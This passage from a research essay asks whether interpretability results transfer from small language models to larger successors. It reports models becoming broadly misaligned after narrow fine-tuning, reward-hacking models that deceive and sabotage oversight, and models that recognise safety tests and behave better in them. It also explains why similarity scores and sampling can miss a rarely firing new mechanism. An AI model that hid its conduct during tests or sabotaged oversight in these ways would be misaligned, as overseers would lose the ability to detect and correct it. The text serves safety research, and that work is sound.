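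Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) when they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

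To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder they had trained on GPT-4o's pre-training data. They compared the activity of its 2.1 million features on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective one represents a toxic persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed their misalignment.

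The direction already worked in the original model, so training on bad advice did not create it. The training made it active on prompts where it had been inactive. In this sense, emergent misalignment is largely a change in how a model uses its features, although training also moves the model's representation of a given prompt further along the persona direction. Wang and colleagues' method could not have found a feature that formed during this training, because the autoencoder's dictionary was already fixed, so their results don't rule out new features.

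A reinforcement learning experiment supports the same interpretation. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, which gives a model very little information from which to learn a villain's character, so the training probably drew on one the model could already represent. In some of its written reasoning, the retrained model described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

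The pattern also appears outside OpenAI's models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with public weights. Misalignment training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature made a previously well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

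*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that safe behaviour in many domains depends on a few shared directions, which training in one domain can suppress or reverse. This would explain how training on insecure code can affect a model's medical advice. It would also mean that a small, well-placed change can alter a model's behaviour in many domains. Such a change would barely affect a similarity score if the directions account for little of the variance in the activations.

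*Follow the Gradient* describes later work in which models trained on different kinds of bad examples converged on a shared linear representation of misalignment. Since misaligned models can converge with one another, convergence is not evidence that a model behaves well.

Optimists can also point to encouraging results in this research. The persona feature distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and in some cases its activity rose before tests of the model's answers revealed a problem. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activations before narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. So knowing what a model represents can help developers anticipate how further training will change its behaviour.

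However, the warning feature was easier to find than it would be in a real case, because Wang and colleagues already had misaligned models to compare with the original and knew which prompts would expose the difference. Misconduct can also take different forms. When they trained a model to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks, it became more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly misaligned.

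### Representing values without acting on them

A model that predicts human writing well needs some representation of what people value, since their values explain much of what they write. It also needs to represent people who ignore or exploit the values of others. For example, predicting a con artist's next line in a novel requires an accurate representation of what the victim cares about and how the con artist will exploit it.

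Suppose two systems each estimate $v(a)$, how strongly people would approve of action $a$. One chooses the action with the highest $v$. The other chooses the most profitable action and uses $v$ to predict which actions people would try to stop. Both need an accurate estimate. A more accurate one helps the first system choose actions people approve of, and helps the second avoid interference without making it more considerate.

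Huh and colleagues propose that certain pressures cause convergence. These pressures reward accurate prediction, so they could make $v$ more alike across models, but they have much less influence on what a model does with $v$. Two models can be equally good at predicting how people will judge an action even if only one of them takes that judgement as a reason to act. The hope for "alignment by default" relies on a good world model containing a concept of human values, but a model could have that concept without acting on it.

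Optimists expect that developers will still need to train the model to act on the concept, but this should be easier if the model already has it. Emergent misalignment research supports them. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 benign examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But as few as 6,000 examples in a single narrow field had caused that misalignment. Good representations may make it easy to train a model to behave either well or badly.

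It is also hard to distinguish the two systems through training, because training rewards behaviour. The profitable action and the approved action are often the same, especially while a supervisor is watching, and both systems then earn the same rewards. Training examples can favour the first system only if they include situations in which the two actions differ and the developer can tell which one the model has chosen.

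### What identical outputs imply

A sceptic who concludes that representation and behaviour are unrelated goes too far. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that behaviour can fix a model's final representation almost completely. Their theorem covers models that compute the probability of each output $y$ as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y')\right)}$$

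In a language model, $f(x)$ is the final vector for the text so far and $g(y)$ is the stored vector for token $y$. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form.

The proof compares two possible next tokens. Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{p(y_A\mid x)}{p(y_B\mid x)}=\bigl(g(y_A)-g(y_B)\bigr)^\top f(x)$$

If a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 and "Sure" a probability of 0.2, the left side is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Any other model with the same probabilities has to produce the same number from its own vectors. Each pair of tokens therefore provides one linear measurement of the final vector. If the vector has $M$ dimensions, $M$ independent measurements determine it. Stacking them gives

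$$L'^\top f'(x)=L^\top f(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f'(x)=A\,f(x)$$

where the columns of $L$ and $L'$ are the differences between token vectors in the two models, and $A$ is an invertible matrix. Two models that give identical probabilities thus have the same final representation up to a linear map, however different their earlier layers are.

The theorem requires outputs varied enough to supply $M$ independent measurements. Language models easily meet this condition because they have tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer dimensions. The two final vectors must also have the same number of dimensions, and the probabilities must match exactly on every input.

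This result helps interpretability because if a linear probe can read a property from the final layer of one model, another linear probe can read it from the final layer of any model with the same outputs. But the theorem shows that identical behaviour implies similar representations, while the optimistic argument has to infer behaviour from similar representations. Keeping every representation $f(x)$ and reversing the sign of every token vector $g(y)$ turns the most likely next token into the least likely one. To infer the outputs, a researcher also has to know the token vectors, which are the last part of the readout.

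### When outputs are only close

No successor gives exactly the same probabilities as its predecessor, so the theorem would be more useful if it also held approximately. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models with close probabilities can still have dissimilar representations. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, weighting each output by its probability under the first model. Standard training minimises a loss that differs from this divergence only by a constant.

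The counterexample is a pair of models that agree on the most likely answer to every input but rank the unlikely answers differently. Making the token vectors longer makes both models more confident, so the unlikely answers contribute less to the divergence. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the models' representations, after the best linear maps, stayed at 0.001 or below.

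Nielsen and colleagues found a milder version in image classifiers trained twice from different starting weights. The activations for trucks lay between those for cars and ships in one network, and between those for cars and horses in the other. The two networks had almost the same test loss, but their representations had an average correlation of only 0.55, so similar performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. However, their outputs weren't nearly identical, as the divergence between them was 1.13. The networks' final representations were also limited to two dimensions, which leaves little room for a common arrangement.

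In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen and colleagues recovered an approximate version of the theorem with a stricter measure. It compares the two models' logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities, and gives unlikely outputs as much weight as likely ones. If the logits are close enough, the final representations must be close to a linear map of each other. A small KL divergence also limits the squared difference in logits, but only up to a factor of

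$$\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a lower limit on the probability that either model gives to any output. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor at least 23 million. In practice the guarantee is empty.

This matters in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. In the follow-up's experiments on image models, students that minimised the KL divergence could match their teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. Students that matched the logits kept these concepts much better. Developers who want distillation to preserve a harmfulness direction may therefore need to choose the training loss accordingly.

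Another experiment in the 2025 paper gives some reason for optimism, because wider networks learned more similar outputs and representations. But the task was simple and used artificial data, so the experiment provides little evidence about language models. All these results concern the final layer, while the refusal and persona directions come from the middle of the network. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the results to earlier layers as an open problem.

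### Testing use directly

Causal transfer tests like those for refusal provide the strongest reply to the sceptics, because they don't depend on similarity scores or on a theorem about outputs. Their result depends on the target model's own later layers, so they give some evidence about how that model uses its representations. In the pair of models with opposite rules, transferring the harmfulness direction from the first model would make the second refuse less, even though every similarity score is 1. Recovery would still be 100%, because the second model's own direction has the same effect, so researchers also have to check whether refusals rise or fall.

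The refusal directions that Armstrong and colleagues transferred between chat models made the target models refuse more often, while random directions had almost no effect. To check whether the change went beyond apologetic phrases, they used a separate safety classifier to judge the targets' answers to harmful requests. It rated 33% to 54% of the answers unsafe when they erased transferred refusal directions, compared with 6% to 8% when they left the models unchanged or erased a random direction. The targets' later layers evidently used the transferred direction to determine whether the model helped.

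Such a test shows how a model uses a representation only under the conditions tested. Suppose a successor refuses harmful requests when the conversation resembles a safety test and answers them otherwise. The old harmfulness direction would trigger refusals on ordinary test prompts as reliably as it did in the predecessor, but it might have no effect during a long coding job. Researchers can check for this by repeating the intervention with the same request in both settings, but only if they suspect that the setting matters.

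## Which internal mechanisms appear abruptly with scale?

A developer can confirm that every mechanism it knows from an old model still works in the successor, but miss one that the old model never had. The optimistic argument therefore needs a last step, which is that no important new mechanism appears in the larger model. Mechanisms that appear abruptly are the most worrying, because when a mechanism grows slowly over several generations, researchers have a chance to find a weak version of it first.

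### Three ways a change can look sudden

A mechanism appears abruptly with scale if it is missing from finished models below a certain size and present in those above it. Mechanisms can also form suddenly during a single training run, as induction heads do. But models of many sizes have induction heads, so a sudden change in training doesn't show that large models contain something small ones lack. A test score can also jump without a jump in anything inside the model, because the test counts only complete success. For example, if an answer has ten tokens and all ten must be right, raising the chance of getting each token right from 70% to 80% to 90% raises the chance of a perfect answer from 3% to 11% to 35%.

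*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) summarises a dispute about "emergent" abilities that centred on these possibilities. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities appear abruptly once a model is large enough. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of these jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing metrics, although they found that about 8% of the sharpest cases in one large benchmark remained.

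Zhao and colleagues propose that chance explains many of the jumps. They trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. If 20% of models succeed at one size and 80% at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a threshold.

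The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the share of perfect answers with a continuous score, the model's highest loss on any single token, so they were not an artefact of the metric. Success also required a minimum size. One-layer models never managed the longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful models appeared abruptly at three layers. But successful models became the majority only at larger sizes, so the smallest size at which a mechanism can form may be well below the size at which it usually forms.

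Another of their experiments is more troubling for continuity. They trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, models with three layers scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The six-layer models followed a rule consistently, but they didn't all follow the same one, despite having the same size and training data.

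All these results concern behaviour, and Zhao and colleagues did not look for the mechanisms. Their evidence from real language models is also indirect. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models and retrained each model 80 times on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions. With 10% multiple-choice data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably learned to give valid answers. Much of this difference was in learning the answer format. Still, developers don't train a frontier model 80 times, so when one has an ability its predecessor lacked, they can't easily tell whether size or luck was responsible.

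### Very large activations

The best-known candidate for a sudden internal change comes from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), a paper on saving memory by running large models with 8-bit numbers. These numbers allow 127 levels on either side of zero. If the largest activation is 60, the levels are about 0.47 apart, and any activation within about 0.24 of zero is rounded to zero. A few huge values can therefore erase most of the information. With the simplest rounding method, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 13.3 to 14.6 in a model with 6.7 billion parameters and from 12.5 to 19.1 in one with 13 billion, which made the larger model worse than the smaller one.

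Dettmers and colleagues searched ten models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters for outlier dimensions, meaning positions in the activation vector whose value is at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and on at least 6% of tokens. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions with outliers rose from 35% to 75%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions. The models' predictions depended on the outlier dimensions. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while doing the same to seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%.

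The same paper contains evidence against reading this as a new structure that appears at a particular size. Dettmers and colleagues set their thresholds so that the smallest model had exactly one outlier dimension, so that model already had a small version of the structure. When they plotted the share of affected layers against perplexity instead of size, the sudden rise became a smooth curve. They conclude that researchers might be able to predict such a change from trends in smaller models. Differences in training may also account for part of the jump, because the models came from different developers. Five of the ten came from Meta, but the one with 6 billion parameters appears to be GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI.

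The cut-off at 6 could exaggerate the jump too, since a layer counts as newly affected even if its largest value only grows from 5.9 to 6.1. The cut-off can't explain the whole change, because the typical size of the outliers also rose steeply once they had reached every layer.

*BERT Busters* (2021) describes a similar phenomenon in much smaller language models, although it defines outliers by the weights that rescale each layer's output. When the researchers trained an eight-layer model from scratch, one outlier dimension began growing gradually after roughly 50,000 steps. The published version of the same model had two such dimensions.

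Later experiments showed that the outliers aren't inevitable in large models. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) kept the architecture fixed and varied the training of 6-billion-parameter models. 8-bit rounding reduced performance by 0.09% in a model trained with a strong penalty on large weights, and by 1.36% in one trained with a weak penalty. The number format used in training also affected the size of the drop. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the best settings, and rounding reduced its performance by only about a quarter of a percent. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model with a modified architecture kept outliers very small while matching the loss of the standard design.

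This case somewhat supports the optimists' view, because what seemed new had small precursors and followed a smooth trend. But it also shows that a training setting few people would consider relevant to safety can make two models of the same size and quality differ in a structure that one of them depends on.

### A change in where models recall facts

A more recent candidate is the mechanism models use to complete sentences such as "The capital of France is". In *Architecture, Not Scale*, a single-author preprint, Venkatesh (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. From a set of 493 simple facts, he kept those each model knew, then removed attention heads to see which the answers depended on. He did the same for sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something.

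| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of the most important head for facts | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on facts lost without attention in layer 0 | 36% | 97% | 93% |
| Layer of the most important head for names | 23 | 0 | 0 |

The layer where removing a component did the most damage shifted from layer 4 in the smaller model to layer 0 (the first layer) in the next size up. Venkatesh calls this a discrete phase transition. The smaller model also recalled facts, so the ability wasn't new. A tool built around the head in layer 4 would have been of little use in the larger model.

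However, three model sizes can't show whether the change was abrupt, only that it happened somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. There was also only one model of each size, so another seed might have given a different result. The account of the smallest model is inconsistent as well. According to the text, eight heads had to be removed to break its recall, but the results table lists one.

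Factual recall and the name task require different computations, yet in both larger models the most important head for each task was in the first layer. That layer may do general processing that everything later depends on. If so, removing its heads would damage almost any task and reveal little about factual recall. Removing the same heads while the model predicts ordinary text would help settle this. If ordinary prediction also collapsed, the transition would be a change in early processing, not in how the models store or retrieve facts.

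### Features that form before performance improves

A mechanism can also seem to appear suddenly because its parts form before performance improves. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten tasks with known solutions, such as binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network. On six of them, the lowest loss the models could reach improved little over a wide range of computing budgets and then fell steeply. Loss is continuous, so an all-or-nothing metric doesn't explain the drop.

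Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the intermediate results that a textbook algorithm would need. Adding two numbers, for example, requires determining whether the previous column produced a carry. The probes could detect some carries while the loss was still almost flat. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features.

Some of these features were essential. In a model that had learned to add 16-bit numbers, removing the carry direction raised the loss from less than one billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Removing the feature for the next digit of the first number made no difference in that model, but it severely damaged a model trained on 32-bit numbers.

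The probes compared models of one size with different amounts of training, and checkpoints within single runs, so they don't show that quiet features form in small models before a large one gains an ability. If that did happen, researchers might find the parts of a dangerous mechanism in a model that still passes behavioural tests. This would be harder than what Naidu and colleagues did, because they knew which intermediate results to look for, and nobody has a standard algorithm for deceiving an overseer. Many quiet features also became harder to read again at the highest training budgets, perhaps because the models had switched to other representations, so an early version of a mechanism may be a poor guide to the finished one.

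### Recognising a test

For alignment, the most important new mechanism might be the ability to recognise a safety test and behave differently in it. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported evidence of such recognition in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates, for each layer, how a small change in the activations affects the chance that the model will produce each token, now or later in the text. Averaging these effects over a thousand texts gives one direction per token. The researchers call the patterns that combine a few of these directions the J-space, and they compare it to a mental workspace because the model can report its contents and use them in reasoning. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

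In some safety tests, the J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" that the model didn't write. Removing these representations sometimes revealed malicious behaviour. So in those cases, the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

The Anthropic results don't show whether this recognition depends on model size. The researchers mainly studied large, finished commercial models, and they write that they don't know how the workspace changes with scale or whether it appears gradually or abruptly in training. A smaller model might have an equally rich workspace, a smaller or less reliable one, or none. The researchers also found the workspace in a model before chat training, so chat training can't be its only source. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a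 partial replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on an open-weight model, but a single model can't establish a trend with scale.

Dehaene and colleagues also discuss a sudden change across layers. When an input is ambiguous, the early layers represent the ambiguity, and later layers quickly settle on one interpretation. This happens while the model processes a single input, so it isn't evidence of a threshold in model size.

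There is some evidence on how the J-space changes with size, but it concerns agreement between models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared 23 models from five families. Agreement in late layers, measured by a version of CKA corrected for small samples, rose by 0.052 for each tenfold increase in the size of both models, and most of the rise came below about 1 billion parameters. Researchers can compute a Jacobian lens for any language model, whether or not it has anything like a workspace, so rising agreement isn't evidence of when a workspace first forms.

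A direct test would give models of increasing size from one family the same pairs of requests, with the two requests in each pair differing only in whether they contain signs of being a test. Researchers could check whether the J-space differs between the two, remove the difference, and see whether the answers change. Using several seeds per size would also help them distinguish a true threshold from a gradual rise in the chance that a model learns to recognize tests. A negative result in a small model would need careful interpretation, because the lens only covers concepts that correspond to a single token.

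### Why a similarity score can miss a new mechanism

Could a developer skip these searches and simply check that the successor's representations resemble the old model's? Suppose an old model's activations vary equally along 100 uncorrelated directions. The successor keeps all of them and adds one of equal strength, which carries a new mechanism. If $v$ is the strength of each direction, $X^\top X$ has $v$ in 100 places on its diagonal, $Y^\top Y$ has it in 101, and $Y^\top X$ has it in the 100 places that the models share. This gives

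$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100v^2}{\sqrt{100v^2}\,\sqrt{101v^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.01}}\approx 0.995$$

Suppose a model has 100 uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and its successor keeps them all and adds one more. The linear CKA between the two models would be 0.995, which is hard to tell from 1 because two training runs of the same model can easily differ by more. Ten new directions would lower the score only to 0.953, although they would account for 9% of the successor's variance. According to Dehaene and colleagues, the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer, so even a structure of that importance could form without much effect on CKA. A new mechanism would lower the score noticeably only if it were unusually strong. For example, a single new direction with ten times the variance of each of the others would lower it to 0.71.

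The calculation also assumes that the new mechanism is active in the test. If it fires on one input in 10,000, the probability that a random sample of 1,000 inputs includes at least one such input is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. A developer would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including one. Even then, the score would barely change. If the mechanism's activation on those rare inputs were three times the typical size of the others, it would lower CKA by about four parts in a billion over a very large sample. And if it fires only in situations that the developer's data never includes, no sample size will help.

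Developers therefore have to look for differences directly, with crosscoders or with prompts chosen to bring them out.

### Are the new mechanisms really new?

Optimists can reply that a larger model mostly learns more of what the smaller one was already learning. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give this idea a precise form in a simple mathematical setting, where a linear model of limited width has to serve many tasks at once. They prove that the best such model keeps the features with the highest utility,

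$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how often task $k$ occurs and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much its feature $j$ contributes. A wider model keeps the same features and adds the next ones on the list.

This orderly process can still look abrupt. For example, a common task might make up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, each with five features that contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The common task's first four features have utilities from 0.95 down to 0.059, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A model with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task. A model with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature, which removes 68% of the error on that task but reduces the error over all tasks by only 3% of its starting value. The rare skill appears at a threshold, but anyone who knew the features' utilities could have predicted it.

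Huang and colleagues also explain why small models have trouble retaining rare skills. A small model learns a little from each example of a rare task, but updates for common tasks overwrite this before the next example. A larger model has already fitted the common tasks well, so those updates are small and the model retains what it learned about the rare task.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters by mixing invented tasks into ordinary training text at controlled frequencies. In one task, the model had to learn a hidden order among 100 tokens and say which of two came first. Larger models learned much rarer tasks than smaller ones. They also found a direction inside the models that encodes the order, and it was more clearly present in larger models and in models that saw the task more often.

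If model size and task frequency can partly substitute for each other, researchers could study some mechanisms of large models early by giving a small model many more examples of the relevant task. Zhao and colleagues cite a related result by Charlie Snell and colleagues, who found that some abilities emerge in smaller models after direct training on the task. But developers have to know which task to add, and they may not know this for a concealed disposition. Huang and colleagues also tested only two invented tasks in their language models and didn't examine larger models.

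A skill can be dangerous even if it is simply the next one the theory expects models to learn. Text about how to deceive an auditor is rare, so the theory predicts that larger models will learn more from it. The first model with enough capacity to learn this kind of deception would have a skill its predecessor lacked, and knowing that the order was predictable in principle would be of little help to its developer.

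New mechanisms may also combine existing features. For example, narrow training on bad advice activated a persona that the model could already represent. Similarly, a successor model might refuse harmful requests only when it detects a test. Its predecessor may already have represented both harm and signs of testing, in which case a search for new features would find none.

The order of skills on the theory's list also depends on the training data and objective, so developers can change it without making the model larger. A model rewarded for completing long tasks will encounter situations that were rare in human text, such as an obstacle it could remove by breaking a rule. If such situations become common in training, the skill of handling them moves up the list, and a trend fitted to earlier, differently trained models would not predict the change.

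## Can small models predict what is inside large ones?

If mechanisms persist as models grow, researchers who understand a small model should be able to predict what they will find in a larger one. Such a prediction tests continuity more directly than a similarity score does, because an experiment can refute it. For example, researchers might predict that a certain circuit will sit in the middle layers and that removing it will halve refusals. A CKA of 0.95, by contrast, is compatible with almost any set of mechanisms.

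### Finding, mapping and forecasting

Researchers can connect a small model to a large one in three ways, depending on how much of the large model they examine first. In retrospective finding, they study the large model and recognise a mechanism they already know from the small one. In mapping, they record the large model's activations, fit a translation from the small model, and check whether a tool built for the small model still works. In forecasting, they commit to a description of the large model's mechanisms before anyone looks inside it.

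Only forecasting prevents researchers from adjusting the claim to fit the result. Someone who finds a circuit that roughly matches the old one can decide afterwards that the differences are minor, and a fitted map can compensate for differences that would have proved a forecast wrong. Nearly all the evidence on mechanisms so far comes from finding or mapping. Researchers found induction heads in large models after the fact and used maps to transfer autoencoders and refusal directions. The proposal to publish small analogs also relies on mapping, because the laboratory would already have the large model.

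*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) is a good example of a retrospective finding. Other researchers had already traced the circuit GPT-2 small uses for the name task described earlier, where the model has to work out that John gave the drink to Mary. Some heads detect the repeated name, "inhibition" heads mark it as one to avoid, and "mover" heads copy the remaining name. Merullo and colleagues found all of these components in GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 small also has heads that lower the probability of every name they attend to, perhaps to keep its predictions from being overconfident. The corresponding head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name, and it was the most important head in the circuit. Someone who had predicted the same circuit in the larger model would therefore have been right about the algorithm but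 wrong about how its most important component behaves.

The same paper does make a prediction, but about a second task in the same model. GPT-2 medium correctly named the colour of one of three objects only 49.6% of the time. About 78% of the most important heads were the same as in the name task, but the inhibition heads sent a noisy signal. Merullo and colleagues used the name circuit as a guide to what those heads should do and adjusted four heads accordingly. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as they had predicted from the name circuit.

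### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, looked retrospectively for a circuit in a much larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how the model gets from the correct answer to a multiple-choice question to the letter that labels it. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time on a standard test, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller models also failed a simpler test that required no knowledge, only matching a given word to its letter, so a forecaster who studied them would have had no circuit to extrapolate from.

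Existing methods worked on the large model. The researchers measured how much each component directly raised the score of the correct letter, and found that 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 of the layers between them) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. They then inserted these components' activations from one question while the model was answering another. The model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question, so the components carry the answer.

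The "correct letter" heads attend to the right letter and raise its probability. They probably only find the letter for an answer that the model has already identified. Lieberum and colleagues remark that one might have expected something closer to an induction head, in which the model copies each letter onto the text of its answer and later looks up the answer to read off the letter. The model can't be using that mechanism, because the heads attend to the letters and not to the answers. A forecast based on induction heads, the best-known circuit in small models, would therefore have got the mechanism wrong.

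Even with full access, the researchers could only partly predict the heads' behaviour. They guessed that the heads detect "the Nth item in a list", in which case replacing A, B, C and D with other labels should make little difference. When the labels were random capital letters, the researchers' simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the model's loss. When the labels were numbers, the model did the task poorly and the heads hardly contributed.

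### Networks that differ only in width

Forecasting looks more promising for networks that differ only in width. It requires a suitable parameterisation, a rule for how the initial weights and learning rates change as layers get wider. The most common is the maximal update parameterisation, or µP. With the Adam optimiser, for example, it halves the learning rate of the hidden weights whenever the width doubles. The aim is for networks of every width to learn features at a similar pace.

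Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained image networks and transformers of many widths in this way. Networks that were wide enough had nearly the same loss throughout training, gave similar answers to individual test examples, and had similar activations and attention patterns. The width they needed depended on the task. On a simple image task, 128 channels per layer were enough for one pass through 5 million images, while ImageNet needed about 512. Transformers trained on Wikipedia text needed a width of about 4,000, well below GPT-3's 12,288. CKA, which measures the similarity between activations, rises by chance in wider layers and may overstate the agreement, but the comparisons of answers and attention patterns don't depend on it.

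On harder tasks, the narrow networks fell behind the wide ones as training went on. Random differences between training runs explain only part of this gap, because averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not match a single wide one. To find the source of such gaps, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, split the improvement at each training step into the part from a few dominant directions in the weights and the part from all the others. In Llama-style transformers, the dominant part was nearly the same at every width. The rest grew with width, especially late in training, and mattered mainly for hard examples. This suggests that a small model is a better guide to how a large one handles common, easy inputs than difficult ones. The split also depends on the optimiser. With a newer one called Muon, the improvement was spread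 over many more directions.

In *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) trained metanetworks, which take another network's weights as input and predict a property of it, such as its accuracy. They trained them only on narrow networks, but the best design still worked on networks up to 42 times wider, provided that those networks used µP. It did less well with the default parameterisation. The metanetwork needs the large network's weights but is not adjusted to them, so this is neither mapping nor forecasting. It is closer to what a developer would want from an inherited tool, such as an old monitor run unchanged on a new model.

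These results do not cover depth. Ma and colleagues tested plain and convolutional networks and left depth to future work. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that a learning rate chosen with µP on a 12-layer image model worked well on models of similar depth, but not on a substantially deeper one. A new chat model usually differs from its predecessor in depth, training data and training methods as well as width. The width results show that forecasts can work when developers scale a model in a controlled way, which is a narrower claim than continuity between successive real-world models.

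### Extrapolating measures of interpretability

Developers routinely use small models to forecast the loss and benchmark scores of large ones, but they rarely try to forecast the large models' internals. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes small-scale experiments as ubiquitous in language model development, for instance in choosing training data.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from the company Guide Labs, comes closest to forecasting a model's internals. It describes Steerling-8B, a model that learns by filling in masked words. Before producing an output, the model passes its activations through a module that represents more than 33,000 labelled concepts, along with unlabelled ones that it learns for itself. The researchers trained small versions with widely varying amounts of compute, fitted curves to the results, and extrapolated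 to the 8-billion-parameter model.

The best curve predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72, so the model typically gave the correct word about 10% less probability than predicted. A simpler curve, which assumed that loss would keep falling at the same rate, predicted 2.25.

They also extrapolated four measures of interpretability, once from total computation alone and once from model size and amount of data separately.

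| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in identifying concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of the output that comes from concepts (0 to 1) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and their labels (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

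Three of the measures were close to the predictions. For the overlap between concepts, one curve's prediction was too high and the other's was too low. The curve that used size and data explained 94% of the variation among the small models, so a close fit to small models did not guarantee an accurate extrapolation. Several of the curves levelled off exactly at a measure's natural limit, such as 1 for a share. Madsen and colleagues say these limits should be read as bounds, not as precise predictions.

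The small test runs also gave no sign that the overlap measure would rise sharply in the final third of the large model's training, after staying low until then. By that point, training was hiding most of the words in each text, and the concept module was getting less help from the correct labels. The researchers had chosen the schedule for hiding words because it did slightly better in small runs. In the full run it was too aggressive, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about a quarter from its peak.

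The paper presents its extrapolations together with the finished model's results, so the study is not strictly a forecast. Its measures are also averages over a module that the company designed, so even perfect predictions wouldn't show which circuits the rest of the model contains. As of October 2026, no researchers appear to have published a forecast of a large language model's mechanisms that they registered before they had access to the model.

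### What a forecast should describe

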